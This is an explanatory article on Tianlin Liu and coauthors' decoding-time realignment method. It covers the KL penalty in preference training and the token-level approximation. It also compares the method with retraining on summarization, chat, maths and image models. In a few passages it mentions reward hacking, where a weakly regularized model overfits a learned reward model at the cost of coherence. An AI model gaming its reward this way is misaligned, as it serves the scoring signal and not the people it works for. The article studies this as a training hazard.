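# Tianlin Liu on choosing the strength of alignment regularization after training

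## The KL penalty and what Liu and coauthors claim about it

Tianlin Liu is a machine-learning researcher and the first author of *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from, and they have to choose how strong to make that penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that this choice matters a great deal and that finding a good value by repeatedly retraining the model takes too much computation. They present a method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), for adjusting the strength after training, while the model is generating text.

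Liu was then a doctoral student at the University of Basel and did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. The claims below come from one paper, which Liu wrote with nine coauthors, seven of whom worked at Google. By August 2026 Liu was on a Google DeepMind team. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), on an open model that generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, lists Liu as a core contributor and also names two of the DeRa coauthors, Daniele Calandriello and Quentin Berthet. Judging by the titles, DeRa is the only one of the twelve publications on ML Anthology's page *Liu, Tianlin* that concerns preference training. Others deal with optimal transport, loss functions and seismic waves.

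### Preference training and its penalty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by drawing tokens one after another. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Having people write good answers costs more than showing them two answers and asking which is better. Preference training uses those comparisons.

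In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods start with a language model, called the reference model, and produce an aligned model.

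The penalty measures how far the aligned model has moved from the reference model. For each answer the aligned model generates, we can divide the probability it gives that answer by the probability the reference model gives it, then take the logarithm. The average of that number over many answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the aligned model favours answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. Developers mostly use the instruction-tuned model as the reference, but they can also use a saved copy from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

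Training then looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(aligned model ‖ reference model)

The number β is the regularization strength. With a large β, the penalty for even a small departure from the reference model exceeds the reward it brings, so the aligned model stays near where it started and learns little from the preferences. With a small β, the reward outweighs the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may then overfit the reward, which is a form of reward hacking, and lose abilities it had before, such as coherence and keeping to the topic.

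Lowering β can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. For an idealised model that can take on any set of probabilities, the best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability and the reward model scores one 0.2 higher. The higher-scoring answer becomes about seven times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and nearly 500 million times as likely at β = 0.01. This does little harm if the 0.2 reflects a real difference in quality, but a quirk that the reward model overrates by 0.2 gets the same boost. Real training only approximates this solution.

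DPO has no separate penalty term, but its loss still includes β. The loss falls as the aligned model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected answer, and β multiplies this difference. With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

### Effect, cost and flexibility

Liu and colleagues make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. They say that β strongly influences how the aligned model turns out, that searching for a good β by retraining takes a lot of compute, and that one can vary the regularization strength after training.

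Developers usually choose β with a sweep, training one model for each candidate value and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues looked at six strengths between 0.01 and 0.2 in their main summarization test, which would ordinarily require six training runs. The compute this takes depends on the kind of training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which builds on DeRa, cites an estimate that repeating the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Six such runs would take at least 420,000 hours. The same paper reports that one full DPO run on a model with about seven billion parameters took three hours and 35 minutes, so six runs would fit into a day. The case for avoiding sweeps to save compute is therefore strong for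 long reinforcement learning and very large models, but rather weak for DPO on a small open model.

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues list among DeRa's advantages its ability to set the regularization strength for "individual users, prompts, or tasks". They present this as something the method allows, and do not argue that users should have such a control. Much of the paper is addressed to developers. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising strengths and then retraining only at those, and in their impact statement they describe it as a way to reduce the number of retraining runs.

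### How much β matters

Liu and colleagues first support the claim about effect with earlier work from OpenAI and Anthropic. By their account, Ziegler and coauthors found in 2019 that models further from the SFT model earned more reward but produced less natural text. In 2020, Stiennon and coauthors trained summarization models to different distances from the SFT model and had people judge the summaries. Quality improved with the first gains in reward and later got worse. In 2022, Bai and coauthors reported that reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence.

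This evidence is about distance from the reference model, and only indirectly about β. A developer sets β, but the resulting distance also depends on the number and size of the training steps. Distance can therefore matter a lot even when a given change in β does very little. The appendix to the DeRa paper contains such a case. Zephyr-7b is an open chat model that its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. When Liu and colleagues retrained it at 0.2, its average score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, fell only slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23.

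Zhu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by running DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with two values of β and two learning rates (the learning rate sets how large a step training takes at each update). They trained all the model's weights in one set of runs and only a small added layer, which they call a layer adapter, in the other. The scores below are win rates in per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark meant to reward the answers people prefer.

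| What Zhu and colleagues trained | Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5e-7 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| All weights | 5e-6 | 31.0 | 9.7 |
| Layer adapter only | 5e-7 | 33.2 | 45.1 |
| Layer adapter only | 5e-6 | 38.3 | 39.9 |

When all weights are trained at the low learning rate, halving β gains 1.2 points, which could easily be noise, since the table reports single scores with no spread. At a learning rate ten times higher, the same halving lowers the score by more than 21 points. The resulting model is hardly better than the SFT model it started from, which scored 8.3, and it is a good deal worse on MT-Bench, scoring 4.56 against the SFT model's 7.43 on the first turn and 7.01 on the second. A likely explanation is that a small β favors moving far from the reference, and large steps move the model there quickly and imprecisely. In the adapter rows, by contrast,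 the smaller β helps a lot at the low learning rate and barely at the high one.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their table that a smaller β brings significant improvements. On Arena-Hard that holds in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth is the collapse. The table covers one model and a factor of two in β, so it provides little evidence about the wider range that Liu and colleagues swept. It does show that the same change in β can make little difference or ruin the result, depending on the learning rate and on which weights are trained. A value that worked in one training run may therefore not work in the next.

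### Training without the penalty

Since 2024 much reinforcement learning has moved to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and some developers of these models have dropped the KL penalty. Many of them start from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty with weight β. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training recipe by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it. *DAPO* argues that RLHF aims to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model that learns long reasoning moves far from it anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.

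They also replaced the reward model, which is prone to reward hacking, with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it does not. This removes much of the reason for the penalty, because there is no learned reward for the model to exploit. Their recipe takes Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where training with plain GRPO reaches only 30. The DAPO researchers list how much each technique adds between 30 and 50, but they do not include removing the penalty, so its effect is not measured.

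Mistral's developers also removed the KL penalty when training their reasoning models. In *Magistral* (2025), they add that the model diverged substantially with or without the penalty, so they saw no justification for the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model. If that is right, β was doing little to restrain the model in this kind of training. Smaller research projects have also dropped the penalty, among them *UloRL* (2025), which follows DAPO, and *DeepTool* (2026), which keeps β in the formula but sets it to 0.0.

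The practice is not universal, even in 2026. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, includes a KL penalty at every token. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, uses one with a weight of 0.1. Its stated purpose is to prevent over-optimization, in which training reward rises while real quality falls. The RLHF studies from 2019 to 2022 raised much the same concern.

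Dropping the penalty can also weaken abilities that a mathematics score doesn't measure. In *APO* (2025), researchers trained two models that handle both images and text, one with the penalty and one without. At most points in training, the model without the penalty did better on MathVista, a test of reasoning about images, but it did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that without the penalty, the model drifts away from the reference model and loses knowledge it used to have.

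The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI reached a compatible view in a much larger project. Its developers keep the KL penalty in their objective and report in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. They present this as an observation from practice, without figures. It bears directly on Liu's subject because DeepSeek-V3.2 learns reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, so one model has to serve domains that benefit from different values of β.

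This narrows the scope of the claim about effect. Liu and colleagues wrote about training on human preferences, and the DAPO researchers exempt that case when they argue against the penalty. Where a rule can check the answer, several teams have found that they can do without β, at least if they care mainly about reasoning scores. The claim about flexibility becomes somewhat stronger, since a strength that suits mathematics may be wrong for conversation, although DeepSeek's developers choose theirs during training rather than afterwards. DeRa can't adjust the strength for models trained with no penalty, because it divides the β used in training by a chosen number, and if that β was zero, the result is always zero.

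## How the strength is changed while the model generates

To use DeRa, a developer needs the reference model and one aligned model trained at some β above zero. The method requires no further training and doesn't use the reward model. Liu and colleagues start from the formula for the best solution to the training problem, which has the same form at every strength. They work out the reward from the two models, then put it into the formula at a different strength.

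### From one strength to another

Take a fixed prompt and write y for a complete answer to it. Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives this answer, and r(y) its reward. The ideal aligned model at strength β, which the previous section described in words, gives the answer this probability:

aligned(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z, the sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, does the rescaling.

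Now suppose the developer would rather have trained at strength β/λ. Dividing the reward by β/λ is the same as multiplying r(y)/β by λ, so the probabilities at the new strength are proportional to:

ref(y) × [e^(r(y)/β)]^λ

The developer may not know the reward, but the first formula, rearranged, supplies the part in brackets:

e^(r(y)/β) = Z × aligned(y) ÷ ref(y)

In other words, the more training raised the probability of an answer, the higher its reward must have been. Substituting this gives the result on which DeRa rests:

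realigned(y) ∝ ref(y) × [aligned(y) ÷ ref(y)]^λ = ref(y)^(1−λ) × aligned(y)^λ

The sign ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to one. Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling.

A product of powers like this is a geometric mixture of the two models. If training doubled the odds of one answer against another, λ = 2 quadruples them, and λ = 0.5 raises them by a factor of about 1.4. At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, which corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. At λ = 1 it is the aligned model, and the strength is β. (The paper's text mistakenly gives the strength at this point as 1.) With β = 0.1, as in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a strength of 0.2 and λ = 10 to a strength of 0.01.

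The same algebra covers several rewards. With one aligned model per reward, the mixture raises each model's probabilities to a separate power (λ₁, λ₂ and so on) and the reference model's probabilities to one minus the sum of those powers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, built a decoding method on a similar combination of models trained for different objectives.

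### One token at a time

The mathematics so far is exact, but a developer can't use it directly because rescaling the mixture requires a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million answers of just two tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the mixture to each next token separately, so that each sum has only one term per token in the vocabulary.

This makes the calculation very simple. A model turns its logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens, into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Raising a probability to the power λ therefore amounts to multiplying its logit by λ, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out. The rule becomes:

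next-token probabilities = softmax[λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits]

Equivalently, DeRa takes the reference logits and adds λ times the change that training made to them. If training raised a token's logit from 2 to 3, DeRa uses 2.5 at λ = 0.5 and 4 at λ = 2.

To generate an answer, the program repeats a short loop:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the answer so far.
2. Combine their logits with the chosen λ and apply softmax.
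3. Draw one token from the resulting probabilities and add it to the answer.
4. Stop if it is the token that marks the end of the answer.

At each step, both models receive the same text so far as input, including tokens that one of them alone would have been unlikely to generate. They also need the same vocabulary, since the rule adds their logits token by token. Because λ is used only in the second step, a program can give each user a different value or change it between turns of a conversation.

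Developers often adjust the probabilities further before drawing a token. For their example answers from Zephyr-7b, Liu and colleagues divided all logits by a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and drew from at most the 50 most likely tokens. These settings are common for chat models, but the resulting answers are not draws from the mixture itself.

### What the token rule leaves out

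Liu and colleagues call the rule an approximation and do not expect it to match a retrained model perfectly. A small example shows where the two differ. Suppose an answer has two tokens, first a or b and then c or d. The reference model gives all four answers the same probability, and training has made ac four times as likely as each of the others.

| Answer | Reference model | Aligned model | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | Token rule, λ = 2 |
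|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.811 |
| ad | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| bc | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| bd | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.069 |

The exact mixture gives ac a probability of 16/19, or about 0.842. The token rule starts with a with probability 25/29 and continues with c with probability 16/17, so it gives ac a probability of only about 0.811. It also gives ad a different probability from bc and bd, although each model gives all three the same probability.

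The rule's choice between c and d is exact, so the whole error comes from the first token. The exact mixture would choose a as the first token 89.5 per cent of the time, while the rule chooses it 86.2 per cent of the time. The difference comes from how the rule treats the factor e^(r/β), which is 4 for ac and 1 for the other answers. When the aligned model chooses its first token, its probability for a reflects the average of the factors for ac and ad, which is 2.5. At λ = 2 the rule squares that average and gets 6.25. The correct calculation squares the two factors first and then averages 16 and 1, which gives 8.5. The rule's value is therefore too low by a factor of 8.5/6.25, or 1.36. After b both factors are 1, so the rule's value needs no correction.

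An average of squares is larger than the square of an average whenever the values differ. For λ above 1, the rule therefore undervalues tokens that can lead to both very good and ordinary answers. For λ between 0 and 1, it overvalues them. The error in the example is smaller in this range, and at λ = 0.5 the rule gives ac 0.408 instead of 0.400. The rule is exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

The error can grow with the length of the answer. Suppose *a* is followed by ten tokens instead of one, and at each of them the aligned model gives one option four times the probability of the other, while the reference model gives both the same probability. After *b*, the two models assign identical probabilities at every token. The missing factor is then 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 22. The exact mixture would produce *a* first in 99.3 per cent of answers, while the rule would still do so in 86.2 per cent.

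Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two calculations differ in a special case that includes the four-answer example. In this case, the reference model gives every answer the same probability, so the exact mixture is the aligned model's probabilities raised to the power λ and rescaled, and the token rule is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/λ. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that these are the same. Their own example shows that the token rule's omission can reverse a preference as well as weaken it. A model gives ab a probability of 0.40, ba and bb 0.25 each, and aa none. (These add up to 0.90, which does not affect the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities of whole answers makes a the more likely first token, by 0.160 to 0.125, but squaring token by token makes b more likely, by 0.250 to 0.160.

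For powers of a single model, *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives a general formula for the missing factor. The factor is a sum over every way the answer could continue, and the token rule is exact only if this sum is the same for all possible next tokens.

Liu later co-wrote *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025), which explains why the factor is so hard to restore. The paper compares models that score whole sequences with models that choose one token at a time, and proves that either kind can represent the other exactly. In the exact conversion, the score of a next token is its immediate score plus a value for everything that could follow it. The main text does not discuss DeRa, but the result applies to it directly. DeRa's mixed logits supply the immediate score, and the logarithm of the missing factor is the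 value of what could follow. In the four-answer example, this value is 0.31 after a and 0 after b.

Computing the value explicitly takes time that grows exponentially with sequence length, so Blondel and colleagues could check their theory numerically only on tiny models with small vocabularies and short sequences. But a model can learn the value implicitly. Retraining therefore has an advantage in principle, because a model retrained at β/λ can learn the look-ahead that suits the new strength, while DeRa reuses the look-ahead that the aligned model learned at β.

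None of this shows how large the error is in a real language model. Chan, Tianyu Liu (not Tianlin Liu) and colleagues measured it in one case in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). They gave GPT-2, a small older model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely after both. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, multiplying the two probabilities either token by token, with rescaling at every step, or for the whole completion. The token method gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely first word after both prompts even if what follows it is not.

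As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these new scores, while the token scores had a correlation of only 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a harder test than DeRa usually faces, because the two prompts ask for very different names, while the KL penalty keeps an aligned model fairly close to its reference. The gap would probably be much smaller at moderate λ, but the experiment shows that the token rule can be very inaccurate on completions of only a few words.

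*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same shortcut to image generators, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The exact mixture over finished images is again impractical to compute, so the method mixes the two models' predictions at each step. Its guarantee covers only λ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the formula can produce an impossible negative variance if the two models' variances differ. With text, softmax returns valid probabilities at any λ, so a developer gets no such warning that λ is too high.

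### Correcting the omission

A program can correct for the missing factor by doing more computation. At every step, the token rule divides by a sum to make the probabilities add up to one. A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, for powers of one model, that the token rule and the whole-answer formula agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every answer. The same algebra holds for DeRa and suggests a remedy. A program can generate many answers with the token rule, record the product for each, and pick one answer with a probability proportional to its product. In the four-answer example, this would give answers that start with "a" the extra weight of 1.36 they lack.

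Chan and colleagues use a more refined version, sequential Monte Carlo. It extends many partial answers in parallel, and from time to time copies those with a high weight and drops those with a low one. As the number of parallel answers grows without limit, the result approaches the exact mixture. They also cite a theorem that the number of samples the simpler remedy needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the exact distribution and the one that generates the samples. Long answers and large λ are therefore likely to need the most samples.

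*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) studies the related problem of raising one model's probabilities to a power. It reports that the available correction methods, including sequential Monte Carlo, do not sample the whole-answer distribution accurately with a realistic amount of compute. Liu and colleagues use the token rule without correction, which is reasonable for a method meant to save computation, as long as the rule comes close enough to retraining in practice.

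### When training misses the optimum

Even a perfect calculation of the mixture would not reproduce a retrained model exactly, because the derivation assumes that the aligned model is the best possible solution at strength β. Real training uses a limited number of steps and limited data, and the model may pick up habits that the reward was not meant to encourage.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues use a result from the original DPO paper that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the reference model's. The mixture formula is therefore always correct for this implied reward, which may differ from the one the developers intended. If training left the aligned model with a tendency to write long answers, the implied reward includes a bonus for length, and a larger λ strengthens that bonus.

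DeRa multiplies the aligned logits by λ, so it also scales any errors in them. If imperfect training has left one token's logit 0.3 too high, its odds are about 1.35 times what they should be. At λ = 10 the error grows to 3 and the odds are about 20 times what they should be, while at λ = 0.5 the error shrinks to 0.15. A model retrained at the weaker penalty would have errors too, but there is no reason to expect this one to be ten times larger. Both the missing look-ahead and the imperfect training are reasons to trust DeRa more between 0 and 1, where it blends two existing models, than far above 1, where it extrapolates beyond them.

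Because the reward is implied, the token rule will also run on almost any pair of models with a shared vocabulary. Liu and colleagues suggest using the public base and instruction-tuned versions of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. One could also mix in a reasoning model trained with no KL penalty. In such cases, λ still controls how much of the change from one model to the other goes into the answer, but β/λ no longer describes a training strength.

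### Computing cost

DeRa runs two models for every token. Liu and colleagues say this doubles decoding time and memory use. To save memory in their Zephyr examples, they loaded both models in a compressed 4-bit format.

For a developer who tries a few values of λ on a test set, the doubling is a small and temporary burden. The developer can then retrain at the best value and get an ordinary model with no extra overhead per answer. Retraining doesn't help a service that wants a different strength for each user or task, since it would need a separate model for each strength.

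An alternative that takes less computation is to average the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of their logits. The new weights are λ times the aligned model's plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's, which gives a single model that runs at normal speed. Liu and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7b and found that it works but performs worse than mixing logits. Shi and colleagues report a similar difference for several rewards, where combining predictions gave 12.8 per cent more overall reward than merging weights. This is not surprising, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, so averaging the weights does not average the logits and the derivation above does not cover it.

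Zhu and colleagues offer two other ways to avoid running two full models. In the first, training-time realignment (TrRa), they choose a λ, compute DeRa's mixed probabilities at each token of some example texts, and train the reference model to match them. In their main test this took 200 steps with 16 examples each, whereas the aligned model used in the mixture had taken 3,800 hours to train on A100 processors. The finished model takes no more computation to run than any other of its size, but its λ is fixed. It also lacks look-ahead, as DeRa does, because it is trained to match probabilities that were mixed one token at a time.

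TrRa can be repeated, with the new model replacing the aligned one. If each round copied its teacher perfectly, two rounds at λ = 2 would equal one round at λ = 4. In practice, a second round at λ = 2 shortened a reasoning model's answers more than one round at λ = 10, so the nominal λ is a poor guide to the strength of a model made this way.

Their other approach keeps λ adjustable. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) introduced it as CLM in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, and the later paper develops it as inference-time realignment (InRa). They copy the model's bottom layer, put the copy before the original layers, and set some of its weights to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this added layer. CLM trains it with DPO, while InRa also allows supervised fine-tuning or TrRa.

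During generation, the text takes two paths through the same network. The path that skips the added layer gives the reference logits, the path through it gives the aligned logits, and the program mixes them with λ as in DeRa. For Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer has 222 million weights, which increases the memory for weights by about three per cent, whereas a second model would double it. Training the layer took 50 minutes, less than a quarter of the time needed to train all the weights.

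Each token still passes through almost the whole network twice. The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to reprocess them, also doubles in size. The cache grows with the text, so the extra memory matters most for long conversations and long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report that the model generates text more slowly as a result, and suggest compressing the cache, since its two halves are probably very similar. Merging the two paths in an early layer would avoid most of the duplication, but they found that it damages the output and often makes the model repeat exclamation marks.

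## How well the adjustment matches retraining, and which strengths suit which tasks

DeRa can replace a sweep only if the mixed model behaves much like a retrained one. Liu and colleagues checked this most thoroughly on summarization. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a Google language model with about 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, and trained a second T5-Large as the reward model. They then aligned the fine-tuned model at β = 0.1 with a policy gradient method, a basic form of reinforcement learning. With λ set to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, DeRa approximated strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and they retrained models at the same strengths for comparison.

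Each model summarized 1,000 posts from the test set. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, picked the better of two summaries, shown in random order to offset any position bias. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates over the whole range, even above λ = 1, where DeRa extrapolates. Both also did better with a weaker penalty than the original 0.1, so a developer could have learned from DeRa alone that the original model was over-regularized.

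Liu and colleagues repeated the test with DPO, again at β = 0.1, and DeRa did better with λ below 1. The same nominal regularization strength on the same task was therefore too weak for DPO but too strong for the other training method. This is a good reason to check the regularization strength of each new model, which DeRa makes possible without retraining.

The win rates have two weaknesses as evidence that DeRa matches retraining. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three points either way. More seriously, a judge that overlooks differences between the two models would make DeRa seem more accurate than it is.

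Liu and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy, which needs no judge. It is how often a model gives the higher average log probability per token to the summary that people preferred in a pair. DeRa and the retrained models had similar accuracy at small λ but diverged as λ grew. In the appendix, the researchers describe this as expected because DeRa is no longer a good approximation above λ = 1, yet in the main text they stress the high agreement in that range. Both can be true, because pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities of texts that neither model wrote, while win rates depend on what the models typically write. Typical output matters more for choosing a strength, so the test supports using DeRa to guide the choice of β, but not treating it as a copy of the retrained model.

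### A larger set of comparisons, with images

Manujith and colleagues presented DeRaDiff, the version for image generators, at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained SDXL, an open image generator, at six strengths from β = 500 to β = 10,000 (the numbers are not comparable with those for language models). They then used each trained model to imitate the other five, which gave 15 pairs with λ between 0 and 1 and 15 with λ above 1. They scored the images for 500 prompts, mainly with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images.

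For λ between 0 and 1, the imitation's average PickScore differed from the retrained model's by a mean of 0.000355, or about 0.15 per cent of the typical score. This small difference is weak evidence of accuracy, because the retrained models' averages all lie between 0.2308 and 0.2314 from β = 1,000 to β = 10,000. When Manujith and colleagues started from the model at β = 2,000 and imitated the three stronger penalties, their average error was about 0.00023. Assuming no change in score would have given an average error of about 0.00027, only slightly more.

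The model at β = 500 is a better test because it scores only 0.2273. Using that score as the estimate for the other five models would give errors of 0.0035 to 0.0041, whereas DeRaDiff's largest error in any of the 15 pairs was 0.0011. DeRaDiff therefore captures a real effect of strengthening the penalty.

Above λ = 1 the average error was 0.0049, about 14 times as large, and the predictions were mostly too low. Starting from the model trained at β = 2,000, DeRaDiff predicted a score of 0.2296 at β = 1,000, where the retrained model scored 0.2314. A developer relying on that prediction would have concluded that the weaker penalty made the model worse, when it made almost no difference. The errors also grew above λ = 1 on two other measures, fivefold on HPS v2, which predicts human preferences, and threefold on CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. It is therefore probably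 best to train one model at the weakest penalty of interest and approximate the stronger ones from it. In their summarization test, Liu and colleagues mostly worked in the other direction, from a penalty of 0.1 down to 0.01.

Training SDXL at one strength took about 336 GPU hours. Manujith and colleagues calculate that one run in place of three, five or ten saves 66.7, 80 or 90 per cent of the computation. They leave out the computation needed to generate test images with two models, which they say is always less than a sweep requires. The calculation applies only if the developer keeps using the mixture. Retraining at the chosen strength adds a second run and reduces the savings to about 33, 60 and 80 per cent.

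### An outside test on newer language models

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper on realignment, Zhu and colleagues ran DeRa at λ = 2 on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on example dialogues, trained it further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference comparisons, and then mixed the two versions. The table gives win rates in per cent on Arena-Hard, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from Alibaba. The β values come from the earlier CLM paper by Zhu and colleagues, which reports the same scores for the DPO models.

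| Model | β in training | β imitated at λ = 2 | DPO model | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 15.6 | 9.9 |

DeRa beat the DPO model in three of four cases, by 8 to 12.5 points. Longer answers, which model judges often favour, do not explain the gains of the two larger models. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which corrects for length, DeRa raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 25.20 to 36.53 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.16 to 28.63.

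The one loss is on the model that already had the weakest penalty. Zhu and colleagues searched values including 0.0005 and chose 0.001 for this model, so a further reduction probably didn't help in retraining either. The gain on Llama-3.2-3B is less clear because DeRa did worse than the DPO model, and slightly worse than the SFT model, on the multi-turn test MT-Bench. DeRa scored 6.30 on the first turn and 5.30 on the second, compared with 6.98 and 6.51 for the DPO model and 6.39 and 5.53 for the SFT model.

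To test whether DeRa predicts the effect of retraining, we need to compare it with a model retrained at half the original β, not just with the original DPO model. Zhu and colleagues trained such a model with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using β = 0.005 and the original learning rate. It scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard, while DeRa, which is supposed to approximate it, scored 58.0. DeRa correctly predicted an improvement over the original model, but it predicted a gain of 12.5 points, and retraining produced a gain of 1.2. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, DeRa predicted a gain of 11.3 points, and retraining produced a gain of 1.7.

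The likely reason is that training stopped far from the best solution. Zhu and colleagues made a single pass over the preference data at a low learning rate, which limits how far the model can move regardless of β. DeRa at λ = 2 doubles the movement that occurred. Liu and colleagues trained their DPO summarizer for 20,000 steps of 64 comparisons each, which probably gave β more time to take effect.

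A much larger change in β does affect the result, even in a single pass. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the added CLM layer on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 at a fixed learning rate raised the Arena-Hard score from 10.5 to 25.4. The learning rate matters at least as much, as the collapse of Qwen2.5-7B at the higher rate showed. Retraining at β/λ can therefore produce different models depending on settings such as the learning rate, and DeRa can't match all of them.

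This is a problem for the plan to find a good strength with DeRa and retrain only at that strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, a developer who followed this plan with the same training recipe would have hoped for a score of 58.0 and got 46.7. To keep the higher score, the developer would have to continue running the mixture or use TrRa to train a model to match it.

The two sets of results come from very different training runs, so they don't really contradict each other, but they do mean that the accuracy of DeRa's predictions above λ = 1 depends on how the developer trains the model. Neither group had people compare DeRa's answers with those of a retrained model. The largest language models compared with retrained versions have about seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger ones.

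### Mathematics, truthfulness and conversation

Liu and colleagues first saw signs that tasks favour different strengths when they tested Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained with β = 0.1. They ran DeRa on MT-Bench with λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The score was close to its peak at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, so changing the strength would do little to improve conversation. They reasoned that a stronger penalty would barely lower the score and might preserve abilities of the SFT model, especially mathematics, which preference training tends to damage. They therefore retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2, the strength that corresponds to λ = 0.5.

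The scores below are for this retrained model and the two original ones, not for DeRa. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs.

| Zephyr-7b | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Aligned model, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained model, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

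Preference training at β = 0.1 lowered the model's maths score by almost two thirds. Retrained at β = 0.2, the model kept about four fifths of the gain in truthfulness and avoided nearly three quarters of the loss in mathematics. Its MT-Bench score was only slightly lower. The higher average comes entirely from GSM8K, since the other five scores taken together fell slightly. The retrained model is clearly the better choice for arithmetic, but has no advantage for chat.

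These two tests have fixed correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on a model judge. It is also DeRa's best practical success in the paper, because a quick sweep on one benchmark led to a single retraining run that improved results on another. But Liu and colleagues do not report DeRa's GSM8K score at λ = 0.5, so it is unclear whether a user would get the same maths score by changing λ.

The CLM experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closer to that, because CLM mixes logits during generation, as DeRa does. These are its scores on Qwen2.5-7B:

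| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.22 | 77.75 | 72.71 | 68.99 | 65.50 |
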